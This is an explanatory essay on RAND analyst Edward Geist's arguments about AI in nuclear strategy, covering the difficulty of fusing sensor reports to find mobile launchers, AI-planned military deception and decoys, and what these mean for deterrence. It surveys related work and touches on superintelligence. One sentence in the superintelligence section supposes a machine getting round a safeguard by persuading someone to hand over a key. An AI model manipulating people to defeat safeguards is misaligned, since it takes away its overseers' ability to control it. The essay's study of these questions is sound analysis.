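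Taken strictly, this argument would rule out most of empirical science. Astronomers have never had perfect instruments, but they find the faulty ones by comparing many. Suppose each of three sensors has a 10 percent chance of missing a given launcher. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But errors in war are often not independent, because bad weather can blind two sensors at once and an enemy who is hiding will try to defeat all three together.

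An attacker also has few ways to check its results. It can test its system on its own trucks or compare the output with a spy's reports, but nobody can observe where the other side would send its launchers in a war that has not happened. The knowledge argument therefore shows that the attacker would have trouble knowing whether its estimate of the launchers' locations was right before staking its survival on it, not that the estimate must be wrong.

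### Why matching reports is hard

Geist's computational argument would apply even if every report were true. Sensor reports don't identify which object is which, so a computer has to work out which reports refer to the same one. Lin describes the general problem as having many possible battlefields that fit the available data. More data would eliminate some of them, but it would also give the computer more to reconcile, and the work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power.

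An example, which is not Geist's, shows how quickly it can grow. Three sensors each report the same ten objects. If the computer takes the first sensor's list as fixed, it can match the second sensor's reports to that list in 10! ways (10 × 9 × 8 and so on down to 1), or about 3.6 million. It can match the third sensor's reports in just as many ways, so there are (10!)², or about 13 trillion, combinations in total. The table assumes a computer that checks a billion combinations every second.

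| Objects reported by each sensor | Possible combinations | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 13 trillion | under 4 hours |
| 11 | 1,600 trillion | 18 days |
| 12 | 230,000 trillion | 7 years |
| 15 | 1.7 trillion trillion | 54 million years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle eleven objects in the four hours, but not twelve.

A problem with many possible combinations can still be solved quickly. There are 3.6 million ways to match ten objects between two sensors, but in 1955 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a method that finds the best match without trying them all. Adding a third sensor makes the problem harder. In 1972 Richard Karp proved that a basic form of three-way matching belongs to a large family of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody has found a method that is always quick. Information fusion in its general form is also NP-hard.

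In complexity theory, a method counts as quick if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a quick method for solving one would provide a quick method for solving everything in NP.

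Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, because they believe P differs from NP. Nobody had proved this by early December 2026, so Geist's computational argument rests on a widely shared assumption. If P equaled NP, a quick method of matching reports would exist in principle. It might still be useless in practice, since a method whose steps grow as the hundredth power of the problem's size also counts as quick.

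To explain the difficulty without mathematics, Geist compares it to a Kafkaesque bureaucracy. Each official needs certain forms before signing, and some first require a new form with different information. Even if no rule is circular and the clerks work overtime, approval may take centuries. Each new sensor report is like another entry on the forms.

### Ordinary cases and approximate answers

Lin admires the book and thinks every strategic analyst should read it, but he gives two reasons why the computational task may not be hopeless. The first is that this result, like those in Geist's 2015 essay, concerns the worst case, and many real battlefields may be far easier. In the illustration, extra data on the objects' rough positions could make the problem easier. If the positions left each of the first sensor's objects with only two plausible partners on each of the other lists, the computer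 would have at most about a million combinations to check instead of 13 trillion.

Lin thinks the decision depends on whether a system's designer can safely say the commander will never meet a worst case. Detailed knowledge of the terrain, the roads and the enemy's habits might justify that claim. A 2023 forum post, *10 quick takes about AGI*, goes further and denies that complexity theory matters in practice for what an AI can do. A machine might exploit a regularity in the particular case, or it might avoid the problem altogether. For example, an attacker could try to kill the leaders who would order the launchers to fire. That danger led Soviet officials to build Perimeter.

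Lin's other reason is that an approximate answer may be good enough. Finding the best answer can take far more computing than finding one guaranteed to be nearly as good. An approximation ratio of 2, for example, guarantees an answer within a factor of two of the best. Yves Crama and Frits Spieksma proved in 1992 that such a guarantee exists for some three-way matching problems. If each group of three reports is scored by the distances between them, with lower scores being better, a quick method built from two-way matches always gives a total within a factor of 1.5 of the lowest possible. But such guarantees depend on assumptions about the problem, and Lin warns that if those assumptions are wrong, the answer may be far from the best.

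In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that there will be classes of problems that a superhuman intelligence could not solve well, even approximately. One candidate close to Geist's subject is reasoning with Bayesian networks, a standard tool for drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximate reasoning with these networks is NP-hard. That too is a worst-case result, and engineers routinely use Bayesian networks successfully.

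### What a disarming strike requires

Lin's two points help an ordinary commander more than they help someone planning to disarm a nuclear power. A tank battalion can fight well when 95 percent of its information is right. But if an enemy has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker locates 95, five will survive to retaliate. Even if the attacker has a 99 percent chance of locating each launcher, independently of the others, it has only about a 37 percent chance of locating all 100.

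An approximation ratio limits the total error but not the error for any particular launcher, so it does not solve this problem. A computer could find a match with almost the lowest possible total error and still place three launchers in the wrong forest. The attacker also cannot give the computer much longer to find a better answer, because the launchers keep moving.

Because of these demands, much of Geist's conclusion holds after all, but an attacker can relax them in some ways. If its computer cannot tell which 100 of 300 possible launcher positions are real, it can strike all 300. That would take 900 warheads at the RAND model's figure of three W88 warheads per launcher, and it would work only if the 300 positions included every real launcher. An attacker with good missile defenses might also accept a few surviving launchers.

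Timing also favors the attacker, which can watch for years and strike when the launchers happen to be easy to follow. The defender has to stay hidden all the time and could lose its forces on a single bad day, so a theorem about the problem's worst case gives it little reassurance.

The computational argument is weaker for small arsenals, because NP-hardness concerns how a problem's difficulty grows with its size. If a country has only a dozen launchers on a few known roads, an ordinary computer may be able to solve the problem in seconds, unless other traffic or decoys add to the number of objects. Karadeniz criticizes the book for saying little about regions such as South Asia. That omission matters here because a conclusion that fits Russia may not fit a country with far fewer weapons.

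Computational difficulty can make a disarming strike harder to plan, but it cannot guarantee that the strike will fail. Limits on the attacker's knowledge are more useful to a defender, because even an attacker with a fast computer and an easy problem would have to trust its data. Both obstacles are greatest when the defender is actively trying to make the data false and the problem hard.

### From hidden missiles to superintelligence

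Geist later studied the limits of AI outside nuclear strategy. The US Air Force had asked RAND to consider broadly what AI cannot do in war, and RAND published its findings in 2024 as a five-volume series, *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. The series covers cybersecurity, aircraft maintenance, wargames and mission planning, which RAND chose partly because they show different kinds of limits. Geist helped write the summary and the volume on wargames (Geist, Frank and Menthe, 2024), which assesses where AI could and could not be useful in them.

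Two of the volumes by his colleagues provide evidence for the knowledge argument. Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied programs that detect network intrusions and malicious software. These programs do worse when the data they are used on differ from their training data, and they need recent data, which limits how much is available for training. Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) trained AI models to predict which parts of the A-10C attack aircraft would fail. The models predicted failures better than the Air Force's existing method and saved money, but they could not make up for the scarcity of wartime data or estimate truly rare events. A system for tracking missile launchers could have the same trouble if it were trained on how they operate in peacetime and then had to find them in a war.

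The volume on mission planning is less favorable to Geist's argument. Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared AI with traditional mathematical optimization at planning a route through enemy air defenses. The AI's plans were typically worse, but it could adapt to new threats and give an aircraft an updated route in seconds rather than minutes. An attacker would need that kind of speed against a launcher that keeps moving, even if the plan was not the best.

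In April 2025 Geist discussed the limits of computers and AI's trouble with military deception on a War on the Rocks podcast, *The Intersection Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025). The same year he applied such limits to superintelligence in a RAND paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. The paper offers, in the words of its subtitle, a "preliminary framework" for identifying fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. In 2015 he had used limits of this kind to argue that Bostrom's fears were overblown, while in the 2025 paper he considered what a superintelligent machine could not do if somebody built one.

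In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, two other RAND researchers, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, propose basing defenses on limits of this kind in computation, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. But the objection that a machine may avoid a problem instead of solving it applies here too, since a machine that cannot break a code may still be able to persuade someone to hand over the key.

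Geist also wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (2026), which RAND published in March, with lead author Joel Predd and three others. They argue that humanity can benefit from AI only if people can live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own future, and if rival powers have a security system stable enough to give them the chance to arrange this. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for Fudan University, highlights their claim that neither the United States nor China wants a future in which it can no longer decide its own course.

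This is a clear change from 2015, when Geist thought the money Bostrom wanted for AI safety would be better spent on existing dangers. It had begun by his 2023 NPR interview, when he called for "a sensible concern for potential risks" without fatalism, and for policies that would hold up against threats people were not yet taking seriously. He still believes that mathematics and missing knowledge limit what any machine can do, but he no longer treats those limits as a reason to put off preparing for very powerful AI.

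## AI as a tool of deception, 2019–2026, and what it does to stability

The limits described in Geist's book would hamper a search for hidden missiles even without interference, and Geist expects the other side to interfere a great deal. He first made that case in *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary for War on the Rocks written with Marjory Blumenthal, a senior policy researcher at RAND. Most strategists had assumed that better information technology would favor "finders", the side looking for concealed forces, over "hiders", the side concealing them. Geist and Blumenthal argued that AI might help hiders at least as much.

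They began by asking why commanders have often been reluctant to rely on deception. It ought to dominate warfare, because a deceiver knows the truth and knows that the enemy is hunting for clues. During the Second World War, British planners persuaded Germany to expect the Allied invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, but their approach was rather improvised. Deception also takes people and equipment away from the fighting, and if the enemy sees through it, the effort is worse than useless.

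AI might make deception more systematic. Geist and Blumenthal's main example was the generative adversarial network, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real examples, and each improves in response to the other's results. The technique was already producing photographs of people who did not exist, and they thought it could also fake the radar image or radio signature of a missile launcher. The side searching for launchers could train software to detect the fakes, but only if it had real examples for comparison. The side hiding the launchers could keep real examples scarce, or add signs of fakery to its genuine transmissions.

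They also described a picture circulated online that looked like a furnished room until the viewer tried to name anything in it. They suggested that an army might create the same effect on a battlefield with decoys, false signals and carefully placed real equipment, so that neither software nor human analysts could make sense of the data.

Later RAND research casts doubt on the more exotic of these tricks. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, including Geist's 2018 co-author Lohn, studied attacks that hide objects from image-recognition software by exploiting its weaknesses. They found that many such attacks require too much knowledge of the enemy's system to be practical, and that older methods are often cheaper and more effective. RAND's summary of their findings adds that combining different kinds of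 sensors weakens the attacks further. These findings weaken the case for fooling software with specially designed images, but not the wider case for hiders, who can still use ordinary camouflage and decoys.

### How a fog-of-war machine would work

Geist and Blumenthal proposed "fog of war machines," automated planners that would make the enemy's information less reliable. In his 2023 book, Geist expanded the idea to include fake images, imitation radio traffic, false radar signals, physical objects designed to fool recognition software, and corrupted data fed to the enemy in real time. He contrasted these tools with WOPR, the military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the 1983 film *WarGames*. He argued that a country needs its own WOPR less than it needs an "Anti-WOPR" that stops the enemy's from working.

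The idea appears again in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), by Burdette, Geist and five other RAND researchers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the report's version as battle-management software for deception.

The hider would first use data from its own operations to model how its forces look to enemy sensors. Software would then search for the plan that causes the most confusion with the decoys, vehicles and crews available. It would send out physical and electronic decoys and time the movements of real units to avoid enemy satellites, whose orbits are predictable. It would also generate fake radio traffic and sometimes let the enemy see real forces.

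Showing real forces can spoil the enemy's method of sorting real from fake. Suppose analysts have noticed that decoys sit in the open while real launchers stay under trees. If the hider occasionally parks a real launcher in the open, the analysts can no longer dismiss everything they see there. The hider reveals one position, which it can change within minutes, but makes many other sightings harder to interpret.

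A rough calculation, not RAND's, shows what decoys could do. Suppose an attacker can see all of a country's 100 mobile launchers and 900 decoys but has to judge which are real. The table assumes three W88 warheads per target, the 2018 RAND study's figure for a ten-minute flight.

| Share of objects the attacker identifies correctly | Objects it attacks | Warheads needed | Real launchers it leaves alone |
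| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95 percent | 140 | 420 | 5 |
| 80 percent | 260 | 780 | 20 |
| It attacks everything | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

Even an attacker who is right 95 percent of the time wastes almost a third of its warheads on decoys and still faces five surviving launchers. But the decoys have to imitate a launcher in every way at once, because a finder that combines photographs, radar and heat readings can reject any decoy that fails one of these tests. Both armies in Ukraine have used decoys that copy the visual, radar and heat signatures of real equipment, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point. The article suggests that underwater drones could imitate missile submarines by adjusting the signals they give off.

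Decoys can also draw fire onto people. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) examines when a country that tricks its enemy into attacking the wrong place becomes responsible for the civilians killed there. The law on this is unsettled even for conventional weapons. In a nuclear attack, a convincing decoy near a town could lead to the deaths of everyone in the town.

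Burdette and colleagues also examine three other contests: quantity against quality, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. Their argument about quantity is the most directly relevant to deception. ScienceBlog gives the example of 300 advanced robotic fighters against 950 cheaper drones, with each fighter nine times as lethal as a drone. Under Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War era, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The fighters score 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones score 950², or 902,500, so the drones win.

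Cheap, uncrewed vehicles would make good decoys because their owner can accept losing them. But the side searching for hidden forces could also use cheap drones to carry more sensors. Lanchester's square law can't be used to determine which side gains more, because it assumes that each side can find and shoot at the other's forces.

The report's other two contests suggest weaknesses in a fog-of-war machine. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to leave armies with a mixture of central direction and local initiative, because units in the field know things that headquarters does not. A central deception planner would lack the same local knowledge, so it might order a launcher across a washed-out bridge or send a decoy somewhere no real crew would go. They also expect AI to help cyber defenders by producing software with fewer flaws, but warn that AI systems will become targets. A planner tracking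 every real launcher and every decoy would be about the most valuable target for an enemy spy.

### Whether hiders will keep their lead

Lin thinks Geist's most important point about stability is one that most analysts leave out, which is that a country will respond when its forces become easier to find. It knows its own weapons better than the attacker does. It can simulate an attack on them, test countermeasures and keep the ones that work, while the attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are. Geist argues that AI would be most useful for this work.

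Lin gives two precedents. Countries responded to missile defenses by putting several independently aimed warheads on each ballistic missile and adding decoys and other aids to get past them. After radar exposed bombers and fighters, air forces jammed it, released clouds of reflective strips called chaff and flew low.

The precedents are encouraging for hiders but not conclusive. Radar has helped air defenses destroy thousands of aircraft, and countermeasures only reduced the losses. A nuclear power can tolerate losses better than an air force can, as long as some of its weapons survive. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that even a low probability of one weapon surviving to retaliate could deter an attack. The hider therefore only has to leave the attacker in doubt, which doesn't require defeating the finder everywhere.

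A hider also has to know that it can be found. During the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed tracked noisy Soviet submarines across long stretches of ocean. Soviet leaders learned how exposed the boats were partly from John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling them secrets in the late 1960s, and later Soviet submarines were much quieter. Lin's pattern held in the end, but a war before then might have caught the Soviet navy unprepared. A finder that makes a breakthrough has good reason to keep it secret, and a hider can test its countermeasures only against sensors it knows about or can imagine.

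Three analysts whom Lin cites expect finders to gain an advantage over hiders. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), Rose Gottemoeller feared that sensors and big data would leave countries unable to guarantee retaliation after a first strike. Geist replies that more sensors bring more data to reconcile, and that the hider will fill those data with falsehoods.

Like Geist, however, Gottemoeller expects countries that hide their nuclear forces to respond. She thought nuclear powers might escape the worst effects if they strengthened deterrence, relied more on defenses or negotiated limits that kept retaliatory forces viable. She and Geist differ mainly over how far countries can rely on concealment.

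In *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Paul Bracken noted that mobile missiles had always been more troublesome than missiles in silos, and that Herman Kahn had listed their problems as early as 1960. He argued that computer vision and large-scale data analysis, used with drones and precision weapons, were now making the hunt for them "faster, cheaper, and better," as the abstract of one of his articles puts it. He made his claims for information fusion later, in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020). Geist thinks the finder is most vulnerable in fusion, because the software has to use approximations, and a hider that understands them could arrange decoys and signals to produce wrong answers.

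Bracken only partly sides with the finder. He called the competition between hunter and hunted the likely central arms race for decades, which implies that neither side will win quickly. Geist and Blumenthal themselves quote his remark about deception that "it is hard to prove it will really work." This is a problem for the hider, whose leaders would be staking the country's survival on a trick they could never fully test. Bracken also expected the effects to vary from country to country.

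James Johnson, in a 2021 article that Lin quotes, was concerned that AI could strengthen drones, hypersonic missiles and cyberweapons while also making new kinds of automatic surveillance possible. He thought countries might then be able to attack a rival's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons, which could make leaders more willing to try. Geist's argument covers only part of this concern. A precise missile is no use against a launcher nobody can find, but better weapons leave a launcher less time to escape once it is found. Geist and Blumenthal similarly conceded that deception can make an attacker misdirect his blows but offers no protection from those that land.

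Lin also cites Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, who suggest that AI might learn an army's routines for dispersing its launchers. A hider could have a computer choose routes and times at random, since people tend to fall into habits. But the launchers would still need fuel, security and roads that could bear their weight, and those needs would give the finder some patterns to learn.

Recent wars show that deception still works against modern surveillance. *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready* (Singer, 2025) cites Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to destroy a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army teaches troops to disguise vehicles from AI, feed it poisoned data and swamp it with noise.

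But Spiderweb fits poorly with the view that deception protects nuclear forces, because the attacker was the one who hid, and the targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Geist and Blumenthal had warned that deception would sometimes favor attackers and sometimes defenders.

Realistic exercises would do more to settle the argument. A navy could order some of its own submarines to hide, let their crews use any decoys they liked, and see how many submarines its best trackers found without being told about the decoys. An army could do the same with launchers. The share of real weapons found would matter most, followed by the number of false alarms and the cost of each extra decoy compared with the cost of detecting it. Repeating the test after each side had studied the last result would show whether the finder's gains lasted. Governments have good reason to keep such results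 secret, so outsiders may never learn them. Even a successful hider would have been tested only against its own country's trackers.

### How deterrence could suffer while the weapons stay safe

According to the abstract of *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, AI could have a huge effect on deterrence and strategic stability even if it does not make retaliatory forces vulnerable. Deception could greatly strengthen or weaken stability. If it hides launchers and submarines, it steadies deterrence by removing the hope of a successful first strike. But if it corrupts a country's warning of an attack, its communications or its judgment of a rival's intentions, it could lead to a war that neither side wanted.

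Geist argues that AI can protect retaliatory forces, but he is much less confident about the consequences. In a passage from his book that the Modern War Institute quotes, he writes that a world dominated by deception "appears incompatible with strategic stability as Westerners have typically conceived of it" and that its consequences are "far from obvious." In a 2023 NPR interview, he called AI's potential for deception "the key development that we should be concerned about." Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, nonetheless takes him to be making the reassuring argument that AI keeps counterforce unreliable and deterrence holds.

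Geist worries mainly that countries will lose the ability to judge the military balance. Geist and Blumenthal predicted a "more jittery world" in which governments know that rivals are hiding something but not what. Governments might suspect that even a sincere offer of openness was a modern Potemkin village. Each side would stay on higher alert, spend more and wear out its forces. Geist also takes seriously the risk of false judgments about an attack, though he told NPR that tricking two nuclear powers into war was still difficult.

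Others focus more on corrupted information. The Modern War Institute article describes scenarios in which software inserts false pictures into a satellite feed or fakes the voice and face of someone in the nuclear chain of command. In Texas National Security Review's *Strategic Stability in a Rapidly Changing World* (2026), Harold Trinkunas discusses how automation and bad data could cause countries to escalate by accident. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025 that AI could encourage riskier nuclear postures and shorten response times without undermining deterrence itself.

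It may be hard for a country to protect its forces with decoys without also confusing its rival. Geist writes in the book that countries will have to "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness." But a rival uses much of that awareness to reassure itself that no attack is coming. Suppose that in a crisis a country sends its 100 launchers and 900 decoys out of their garrisons. It means only to protect the launchers, but its rival sees what might be 1,000 launchers preparing to fire. The country could avoid this particular alarm by keeping the decoys moving in peacetime, so that their movements in a crisis wouldn't be unusual.

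The effect of deception on stability also depends on whether the hider creates doubt or false confidence. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) presents a mathematical model of two opponents who scout each other's preparations. In the model, decoys can reduce a player's chance of winning to no better than even when the player expects them, but they do the most damage to an unsuspecting player who forces a fight. Luring an enemy into a hopeless attack is a success in an ordinary war but a disaster in nuclear deterrence, where the hider wanted to prevent the attack. A finder who thinks it has located every launcher may strike, whereas one who cannot tell which of 1,000 objects are real has good reason not to.

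In his book, Geist borrows the term "multistability" from cognitive science, where it describes something people can reasonably see in more than one way, such as a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A country could deliberately create situations that its rival can interpret in several ways and cannot quickly resolve. Such ambiguity might discourage a first strike, but it could also hide a threat that the country wanted its rival to notice. Lonergan points out that deterrence depends on clear threats and on reassurance that a rival who shows restraint will not be punished, and opacity makes both harder to convey.

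The Modern War Institute article reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. Uncertainty about the nuclear balance may reduce the pressure to strike first, but it may also encourage countries to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. In the terms of Geist's field, first-strike stability would improve while arms-race stability would worsen. Crisis stability could improve or worsen, depending on whether frightened leaders respond to doubt by waiting or by assuming the worst.

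The book offers no specific proposals for arms control or crisis management, a serious gap if deception becomes as common as Geist expects. States could perhaps hide where their weapons are without hiding how many they have. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to shuffle 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. Soviet planners would not have known which shelters held missiles, but the Americans could have opened the shelters periodically so that Soviet satellites could check the total. President Ronald Reagan canceled the plan in 1981. New START later barred either side from using concealment to impede the other's satellite monitoring of compliance, but that rule lapsed with the treaty.
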